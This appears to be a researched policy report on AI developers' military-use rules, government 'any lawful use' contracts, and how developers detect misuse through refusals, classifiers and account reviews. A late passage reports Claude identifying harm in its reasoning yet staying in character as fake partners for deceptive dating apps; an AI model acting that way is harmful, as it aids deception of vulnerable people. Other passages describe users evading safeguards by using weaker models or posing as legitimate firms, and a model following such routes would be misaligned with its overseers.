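The first two reasons do little to explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge. The 2018 pledge covered technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, so Google could have sold a general-purpose model to an army without breaking it. The common frameworks are mostly about managing risk and don't replace a promise not to build weapons. Only the argument from competition bears on weapons, and it has serious support. The investor Peter Thiel made a blunter version in 2019, saying that when the choice is between the United States and China, working with the US government is always the ethical decision. Anyone who accepts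 that argument should want the pledge gone. However, Hassabis said in an interview after the update that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner calls irreconcilable with the post.

### The staff response in 2026

The removal had its first big test in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies for "any lawful use" terms. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. It went to senior policy staff, who never replied.

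A larger letter followed in April. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported hundreds of signatures on April 27, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that more than 20 directors and vice-presidents had signed openly. The signatories argued that Google could guarantee it would not become associated with harmful uses only by refusing all classified work. Google signed the Pentagon deal within days. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reported that the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures.

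In May, DeepMind workers in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions. Their demands included the return of the 2018 pledge, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of members of one of the unions, the Communication Workers Union, voted in favour of the request. Google replied that the process was at an early stage and that DeepMind's employees as a whole had not voted.

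Turner resigned on June 9, and *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's resignation three days later. By August, several employees had publicly given the Pentagon deal as their reason for quitting, according to *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October, objecting to Google's contracts with both the US and Israel.

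Google replied that month that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes its acceptable use policy and its AI Principles. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews, reports both this reply and criticism from Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who had just resigned. Kirsch said Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI. Compliance with the principles also assures less than it did before 2025, because Google has removed the parts on weapons and surveillance.

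Staff had less leverage in 2026 than in 2018, partly because layoffs had made workers easier to replace. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google could point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that the government had labelled Anthropic, the one company that refused, a supply chain risk.

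### How a developer changes its own rules

A developer can amend its published policy without the agreement of a regulator or any other outside body. It posts the new text and sets a date, and under standard terms a customer who keeps using the service accepts the change. OpenAI warned users in its February 2023 policy that its policies "may change as we learn more about use and abuse".

OpenAI has begun giving users more notice of policy changes. It did not announce the January 2024 edit in advance. Someone printed the October 2025 rewrite from OpenAI's website on October 3, so users had at least 26 days before it took effect. They had 30 days for the 2026 rewrite. Customers can use this time to adjust or leave, but they have no vote on the changes.

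Customers with negotiated contracts have more protection from policy changes. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026) states that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. A ministry with negotiated permission for a use can therefore keep that permission when OpenAI tightens the public rules, at least until the contract ends.

Loosening a rule is easier still, because customers lose nothing and have no reason to object. The people most likely to object are the company's employees, and civilians in places where an army uses the model, but neither group is a party to the terms. Google's principles weren't even an agreement with customers. The 2014 sale of DeepMind did involve a contract, but outsiders can't normally enforce other people's contracts, and Hassabis, who had sought the promise, co-wrote the post that replaced the principles.

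Saved copies of the policies have been the best way to expose changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* put screenshots of the old and new policies side by side, which revealed what the changelog had left out. ConductAtlas now keeps a *Provision record* for OpenAI's weapons clause, and OpenAI links to the previous version from its policy page. These records show when the public wording changes, but not whether a company has made a private exception or quietly stopped enforcing a rule.

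Press coverage led OpenAI to give the DARPA explanation within days, but the company did not restore the military clause. Prominent outsiders had little effect on Google's deal. Turner asked well-known AI researchers to speak out against the Pentagon's demands and says that none issued the statement he wanted.

Staff pressure has worked best, though unevenly. The 2018 protest ended Google's part in Maven and produced a pledge that lasted more than six and a half years. The Pentagon still had willing suppliers, and the head of its Defense Innovation Unit said in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for a recent AI project. Nolan reports that OpenAI's 2026 deal with the Pentagon set off staff dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, after which its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised to renegotiate parts of the deal. That promise covered only one contract,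 and OpenAI didn't change its published policy until the autumn.

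## The separate terms written for governments

Developers have written separate terms for governments since at least 2024, and for military customers those terms now matter more than the published policies. An exception usually starts with a sale, when an agency or one of its contractors asks for terms that allow a use the public policy forbids. If the developer agrees, the two sides put the new terms in a contract or a special version of the usage policy.

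In its current policy, Anthropic reserves the right to make exceptions for governments but does not promise to publish the terms or name the customers. The public may hear about an exception from a press release or a leak, but it sees the wording only if the company publishes an extract, somebody leaks it or a dispute reaches court.

Agencies have ordinary reasons to want different terms. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Research on a dangerous pathogen can look much like an attempt to weaponise it, so a safeguard designed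 for unknown users will sometimes block people who work to stop outbreaks.

### Anthropic's and Meta's exceptions

Anthropic announced its first exceptions in June 2024. They let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering human trafficking or foreign influence campaigns and giving early warning of military action. Anthropic's bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies.

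The exception later grew much wider. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, the policy covering the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well as analysis. Two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, remained in force throughout.

The parties that agreed to this policy were the Pentagon's "platform partners", the companies whose software the department used to access Claude. In July 2025, Anthropic also signed an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. A month later, it agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, to offer its government models to all three branches.

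On November 4, 2024, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use of its Llama models for US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes, which the licence forbade. Meta extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that month. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

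Meta left the military ban in the Llama licence and announced separately who was exempt, so a contractor can't tell from the licence alone that it may use the models for military work. Anyone could already download the models and use them without an exemption, as the Chinese researchers had done, so the exemption mattered mainly to companies that comply with licences.

### OpenAI's case-by-case approval

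OpenAI's exceptions began with mild uses. In an early post on national security, OpenAI mentioned bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory and US aid workers who used ChatGPT to reduce paperwork. The company now decides such cases under its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which it published on July 8, 2026, and explained in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the drafting process, which included listening sessions with staff. The Principles also apply to existing work, including the Pentagon agreement signed in February.

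OpenAI first assesses the prospective partner. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, but an alliance alone does not qualify a government. OpenAI also considers human rights, legal protections for individuals and how well outside bodies can oversee the agency. It concedes that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Strategic interests may count in their favour but should not be decisive. This would allow a deal with a friendly autocracy, and the Principles give no example of a country that would not qualify.

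An eligible partner still needs approval for the specific use. The Principles allow intelligence operations and both offensive and defensive military operations, provided they stay within OpenAI's limits on surveillance, human judgment and accountability. In 2024 OpenAI justified its work with Anduril as defensive. It now rejects the distinction between offensive and defensive operations as a test of what is allowed, because the same operation can look like either depending on its purpose and context. The new position is more candid, but it removes a limit that outsiders could at least have argued about.

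OpenAI compares the approval process to the common law, in which judges' decisions build up into rules, and expects its own decisions to form a body of "case law". Courts publish their judgments so that people can rely on them and criticise them, but OpenAI promises to share its precedents only "with the company", and only as far as legal and security obligations allow. The Principles mention a "set process" but do not say who decides or offer any appeal.

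OpenAI makes a demanding commitment on oversight. It says it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". For high-risk work, it wants government oversight officials to have access, backed where necessary by audit logs or classifiers. This would be a substantial condition if OpenAI refused a contract because of it.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

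On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The principle behind the order is that the government, rather than a vendor, decides how to use force. There is also a practical argument for it, since Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, with parts that the department could swap easily. That is harder if staff must compare several companies' usage policies each time, and a commander who switches models during an operation could find that a previously permitted task is now forbidden. The memorandum also states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh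 the risks of imperfect alignment".

The department had not published the standard wording when LexBlog described the order. Of the agreements that followed, OpenAI's uses "all lawful purposes" and Google's uses "any lawful government purpose", while an announcement covering a larger group uses "lawful operational use". These differences suggest that the department negotiated at least some of the language company by company.

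President Trump extended the policy to other national security agencies on June 5 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* is somewhat narrower. It covers companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" of the kind it targets, and applies only as far as the law permits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also describes it as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use.

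A company might therefore be safe if it negotiates one restriction but at risk if it keeps objecting. The memorandum also allows waivers. Breaking Defense pointed out that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos at the time, so the government had a reason to want a waiver.

NSPM-11 goes further than the January order in one respect. It requires suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a system that troops depend on, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reported. A military has a good reason for this rule, since a model that changes overnight could put lives at risk. But the rule could also require a developer to get approval before tightening its classifiers in response to misuse.

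According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the memorandum forbids the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The ban has some value as an instruction to staff, but it does not cover surveillance that is lawful because Congress has not yet dealt with it, which is the kind that worries Anthropic.

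### A clause for the rest of the government

GSA drafted a similar term for federal purchases generally. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026 draft) would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain its model. The main contractor would also have been responsible for the conduct of any AI company whose model it used. For example, a small software firm that built its product on Claude would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance, even though it could not change Anthropic's rules.

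The draft would have let the parties to an individual order agree to change the licence. Industry still objected, and GSA narrowed the licence in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised version covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order.

GSA issued the final clause in the autumn, and it took effect on October 19. The clause is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use the clause at once and add it to existing contracts. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days of a material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, and the government may suspend use of a model at any time.

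Neither Will nor the law firm Wiley reports that GSA restored the "any lawful" licence. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* does report that the clause overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service. The effect on a usage policy depends on what the agency has bought. If a contract names a task that the supplier's public policy forbids, the agency has a good argument that the clause overrides the policy. If the agency wants a new use mid-contract, its argument is weaker than it would have been under the March draft.

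### The weapons limit in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI published the main clauses of its Pentagon agreement on February 28, 2026. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Any use must also meet operational requirements and follow "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, so they hardly restrain it. The protocols might restrain it more, but the published text does not identify them.

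The weapons limit bars the department from using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Its strength therefore depends on rules set elsewhere. The word "independently" also allows a model to recommend targets to an operator, even one who approves them in bulk.

Statutes add few restrictions. Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth in July that no law prohibits the department's use of lethal autonomous weapons (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. The remaining restrictions come from department policy, above all Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023.

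The directive permits autonomous weapons. As the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains, it sets out how the department approves their development and deployment, and it separates weapons by what the human operator does:

- With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the targets or the specific group of targets.
- With a supervised autonomous weapon, the operator can watch and stop an attack.
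- With a fully autonomous weapon, the operator activates the system and need do nothing more.

All three must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone has to assess the setting and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander could study a stretch of sea, conclude that only enemy vessels are there and release drones that pick out and attack ships without further instructions. That could comply with the directive if the weapon had gone through the required approval and testing.

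The wording of OpenAI's limit is a problem because the contract refers to "human control", but the directive requires human judgment. The Congressional Research Service says explicitly that such judgment does not mean manual control of the weapon. Read literally, the contract limits the use of OpenAI's models only where department policy requires human control, and the main policy on the subject does not require it.

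OpenAI can reasonably answer that courts try not to read a contract in a way that leaves one of its terms without effect, and that the clause makes sense if "human control" means whatever human involvement the directive requires. On that reading, a commander who used an OpenAI model in an unapproved weapon would break the contract as well as department policy. This would benefit OpenAI, because an outside company normally cannot enforce the Pentagon's internal rules.

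Even on this reading, the contract falls short of the red line OpenAI announced, which ruled out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon that passed the directive's tests would be lawful and consistent with policy, so the contract would not prohibit it. The contract's next sentence even provides for some military use of this kind by requiring "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" for any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. OpenAI relies on cloud-only deployment and cleared staff to enforce the rest of its red line.

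The limit on other high-stakes decisions works the same way. It covers only decisions that already need a human's approval "under the same authorities", so the contract adds no new approval requirement.

### The surveillance wording

The February text dealt with surveillance mostly by listing existing law, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, which governs much US intelligence work. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but almost any internal rule is a constraint, so the ban excluded little. The text prohibited use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and by other law.

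OpenAI and the department added stronger language on March 2. The main term bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence records the department's understanding that this bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

A lawyer could make a good case for OpenAI's deal from this text. The new wording omits the word "mass", so deliberately tracking even one American would break it. The contract prohibits using location data bought from brokers to track Americans. Buying that data is often legal, so the clause goes beyond the law at least on that point. Because the department put its understanding in writing, it will also find it harder to argue later that it meant something narrower.

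The first objection to the wording concerns "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' messages while targeting someone else, a practice known as incidental collection. Suppose an analyst gives a model a foreign arms dealer's emails and asks for a map of the dealer's contacts. Any Americans among them will appear on the map, though the analyst did not set out to watch them. Searching the same emails for a particular American would be deliberate.

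Bulk data is harder to classify. The department might buy the location records of everyone in a city and use a model to look for foreign agents. It could say its purpose was foreign intelligence and any tracking of residents was a side effect. OpenAI could reply that running a model over data known to consist mostly of Americans' movements is a deliberate act, and that the parties mentioned purchased data in order to cover it. OpenAI's argument is stronger, but the published clauses do not say who would settle the dispute. Warren asked the department whether its AI contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

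The March addition opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could argue limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The sentence on purchased data counts against this reading, because that sentence would then have almost no effect.

The clause also covers only "U.S. persons", which in surveillance law mainly means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Chicago would probably fall outside it. OpenAI's Principles cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction. They commit OpenAI to object to such monitoring, but they are not a promise by the department.

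OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This may be the most important restriction, since it excludes the agencies most likely to handle large amounts of intercepted data, but it does not appear in the two clauses that OpenAI quoted.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

The government can change many of the rules these limits depend on. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits on its models.

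The published wording only partly supports this claim. The contract gives a date for Directive 3000.09, January 25, 2023, which a lawyer would expect to fix the version. But that date appears in the sentence about testing, and the sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the surveillance act of 1978 are part of the laws' common names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. "Applicable" law would normally mean the law that applies when somebody uses the system.

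Some arguments also support OpenAI's side. American courts have long treated the law in force at signing as part of a contract, unless the parties provide otherwise. OpenAI published only what it called the relevant language, so an unpublished definition could fix the date for every law and policy mentioned. Its public explanation, issued the day after the deal, is also some evidence of what it believed it had signed, though it would be much better evidence if the department had said the same.

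NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and his January memorandum had already created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, such as Directive 3000.09. If the department rewrote the directive to require less human judgment for some weapons, OpenAI's limit would stay the same only if the contract freezes the 2023 policy. Otherwise, the rewrite would loosen the limit. The department would have to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days, under a 2023 law, but would not need OpenAI's consent.

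### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google agreed to terms for classified work in April 2026. According to The Next Web, the central limit is that the department "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause explicitly includes target selection, which does not appear in OpenAI's published weapons clause.

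In other respects Google's wording is weaker. It uses "should not", which is advisory, rather than "shall not" or "will not", which would make a firm ban. The condition about human oversight may also apply to both uses, which would let the department carry out mass domestic surveillance with appropriate human supervision. Google's own statement has the same ambiguity. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said that AI should not be used for either purpose "without appropriate human oversight".

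The agreement denies Google any right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reported that it also requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety stack. This may be a bigger difference between the two deals than any in their weapons clauses, although Google can fairly argue that a customer needs some control over filters designed for the public.

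Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed in February to supply Grok for classified systems. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) places the deal under the same "any lawful use" standard as OpenAI's and Google's. Built In describes the three deals' language as similar, but xAI's text is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains any limit on surveillance or weapons.

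On May 1 the department announced agreements with a larger group of companies for its classified networks. DW counted seven: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that works on open models. Warren also lists Oracle. The department disclosed the "lawful operational use" standard and almost nothing else about the terms.

Senator Warren asked for the full text by July 20. She also had to ask whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the department had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The last question bears on OpenAI's statement that it asked the Pentagon to make OpenAI's terms available to every AI lab.

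The table compares the known limits. "Who decides" means who settles whether a use is acceptable, as far as the public wording shows.

| Terms | Limit | Exact condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon policy, before the dispute | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | None reported: both barred outright | Anthropic set the limits; the department had to seek its agreement to change them |
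| OpenAI's Pentagon contract: weapons | Independently directing autonomous weapons | Only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Mostly the department, which writes the policy |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract: other high-stakes decisions | Taking over the decision from a human | Only where the same rules require human approval | Congress and the department |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract: surveillance | Domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals | Must be intentional or "deliberate"; covers purchased data | Not stated |
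| OpenAI's Principles | Use of force; mass domestic surveillance | Force needs "appropriate human judgment"; surveillance must not be "unauthorized or unconstrained" | OpenAI, case by case |
| Google's Pentagon contract | Domestic mass surveillance; autonomous weapons, including target selection | "Should not" be used "without appropriate human oversight and control" | The government; Google has no veto over lawful decisions |
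| xAI's Pentagon contract | None published | "Any lawful use" | The government |
| Other companies in the May 2026 agreements | None published | "Lawful operational use" | The government |
| Meta's Llama exception | Military ban lifted | The user must be a named government or an approved contractor | Meta, which chooses the countries |

### Governments outside the United States

Other governments have their own arrangements, and even less of the wording is public. In July 2026 OpenAI listed cyber defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, and work with Britain on cybersecurity and AI testing. It had also widened access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, for selected allied partners in public health and biodefence. These programmes give trusted users abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. OpenAI's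 announcement includes none of the contracts, so it is unclear whether any ally has asked for an "any lawful use" term.

The closest known parallel is Project Nimbus, Israel's cloud computing contract with Google and Amazon. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract bars the companies from cutting off the Israeli government's access, even if the government breaks their terms of service. Israel had anticipated that employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw, so it secured this protection in 2021, well before the Pentagon began asking AI developers for something similar.

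## How developers detect and stop forbidden use on their own services

Most customers have no government exception, so the published policy applies to them in full and the developer has to detect violations. Violations are easier to detect on the developer's own service because every prompt passes through its servers, while it sees much less of most government deployments. The developer can turn customers away before giving them access, train the model to refuse forbidden requests, scan conversations as they happen and review whole accounts afterwards.

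### Checks before the first prompt

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to serve some countries. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on the misuse of Claude, lists China, Russia and Iran as unsupported. OpenAI also bars users in China, as it notes in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve any firm that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever the firm operates.

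A regional rule is crude, because it shuts out Chinese hospitals as well as the Chinese navy, but it is much easier to apply than a weapons clause. The developer only has to establish where users are or who owns them, not what their work is for. Two of the biology cases in Anthropic's report involved research on toxins with both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic banned those accounts for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to prove that anyone wanted a weapon.

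Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check. Resale is a particular problem because it hides the real users. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models.

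These barriers stop casual users better than determined ones. Five of the six weapons cases in Anthropic's report involved people in China or Russia, who should not have had access.

### The model's refusal and the classifiers

If a user who has gained access asks for software to steer a small rocket towards a moving target, the first obstacle is the model itself. The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company trains Claude to refuse. A written "constitution" sets out ethical principles, and human trainers review the model's answers and reinforce the safer ones over thousands of rounds. Anthropic aims to teach Claude why a request is harmful, so that it can recognise harmful requests disguised as fiction or role play, many of which a list of banned topics would miss.

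Trained refusal works best when the harm is plain. An Iranian user building tools to spy on people inside Iran made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the user's individual requests looked harmless. Recognising harm doesn't always lead to a refusal. Claude played fake partners in a network of deceptive dating apps. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

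Classifiers are the second obstacle, and can stop an answer that the model would otherwise give. Anthropic's are versions of Claude, each instructed or specially trained to look for one kind of violation, and several can run on the same conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists a similar mixture of classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with known illegal ones. If the rocket request gets past Claude's training, the classifiers for explosives and weapons development that Anthropic launched in 2026 may still stop it.

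A developer can make these safeguards stricter on its more capable models, which can limit the harm from users it fails to keep out. Anthropic found that a researcher in an unsupported region had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher had used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. The company is judging its own product, but its estimate is consistent with the older models' limited ability in biology.

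### Why most alerts are false

Violations are rare, so even an accurate classifier is a poor basis for punishment. In an invented example, a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 breaks a particular rule. The classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It therefore flags 950 violations and about 100,000 conversations that did not break the rule.

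| | Conversations | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 1,000 | 950 |
| Do not break it | 99,999,000 | 99,999 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,949 |

Only 950 of the 100,949 alerts are correct, or 0.94%. The classifier rarely flags an innocent conversation, but there are so many innocent conversations that false alerts outnumber correct ones by about 105 to 1. At five minutes per alert, staff would need more than 8,000 hours to review them all.

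A developer can reduce the number of flagged conversations that staff review by adding a second filter. Suppose a slower, more accurate model checks every flagged conversation and passes on 90% of the real violations and 1% of the false alarms. Staff then receive 855 real violations and about 1,000 false alarms, so 46% of the cases they review are real. However, the service now misses 145 violations instead of 50. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the two classifiers are likely to misjudge many of the same conversations.

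Counting alerts by account also helps, but less than it would if false alarms were random. In that case, an innocent user with 100 conversations would have nearly a 10% chance of setting off at least one, but less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of setting off three. In practice, a virologist or a historian of artillery may set off the same classifier every week for the same innocent reason, and a simple count would not distinguish them from someone who repeatedly attempts forbidden use.

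So it makes sense to let a classifier block an answer on weak evidence but to require stronger evidence before closing an account. In the illustration, wrongful blocks spoil one innocent conversation in a thousand, while a wrongful ban might deprive a business of a tool it runs on. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference by warning users that its real-time safeguards may block an output and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

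### Purposes that the text does not reveal

How many false alarms a classifier raises depends heavily on the rule it enforces. Requests about CBRN weapons are often easy to recognize, because they name specific agents and ways of making them more harmful, and few people have an everyday reason to ask. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, then build them into live virus. The danger is clear without knowing anything about the applicants. They also planned to do the work at a military research institute, and the combination of content and location led Anthropic to investigate further.

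Biology has a grey area as well, because research on new toxins could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Claude helped with the two toxin projects largely unhindered. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. It concludes that where it can't reliably tell what a user intends, no classifier can allow the good uses while blocking the bad ones.

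Nearly all military logistics requests are hard to classify as allowed or forbidden. If an armoured brigade asked for a timetable to move 200 lorries along a road with weak bridges, its request would look like one from a freight company. A classifier sensitive enough to catch the brigade's request would also flag requests from freight companies.

Anthropic faced this problem with a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, requests that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". The strongest evidence was elsewhere in the account, in briefings to the manager's director on how to get round European trade controls.

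Targeting can be just as hard to detect early. An Iran-linked user had Claude help compile handbooks on US naval forces from captions on public photographs, ship and aircraft transponder codes, and commercial satellite images. Journalists and ship enthusiasts use the same material. The work became targeting when the user combined this material into recommendations about what to attack, so a classifier that checked only the early requests would have had little evidence of it.

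Users may also lie about their purpose. One who was drafting plans for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Even honest users can be mistaken about what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Developers also block people they would want to help, because they don't know what those users are trying to do. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic responded by allowing uses suited to the agency's "mission and expertise". The problem was still only "now almost resolved" according to an email from negotiations that began in December 2025. When Anthropic later sued the government, the government's briefs repeatedly cited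 the episode. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

Knowing who was asking solved the agency's problem. Verification programmes apply the same idea to customers in general. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, and accepted applicants get access with adjusted safeguards. A company that tests banks' defences can then ask how an attack works without a classifier blocking the exchange. Anthropic now argues that such programmes are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities.

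Verification favours established institutions over independent researchers, and a credible institution does not guarantee that the work is harmless, as the chikungunya application shows. Anthropic's policy mentions no such programme for conventional weapons or military planning. Armed forces that want those uses have to negotiate a government exception.

### Review, bans and appeals

A single alert about forbidden use may lead only to a blocked answer. If the alerts continue, Anthropic can warn the user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or close the account. For business customers who connect to Claude through its programming interface, the company bases warnings on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, according to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. This gives a firm with thousands of users a reason to police them.

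Human investigators handle serious cases. Unlike a classifier reading one conversation, they can compare sessions weeks apart, examine technical data about the account and trace other accounts that belong to the same people. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing a swarm of explosive drones. Eight of the nine contained nothing but ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who saw only those eight would have cleared them.

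Investigators also look for evidence outside the service. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes a user it linked to Chinese law enforcement, who wrote about operations against critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI says it found online activity that matched some of the tactics. ChatGPT had refused to help this user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI learned far more from those reports than from the refused request. Developers also share leads with one another, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence operation in Kenya.

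These methods depend on the developer keeping records of what users type, which reduces users' privacy. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep no record of their conversations. That protects trade secrets and medical data, but it leaves investigators little to examine, and Anthropic says people have abused such agreements. The company considers some data retention necessary to offer help with advanced biology safely.

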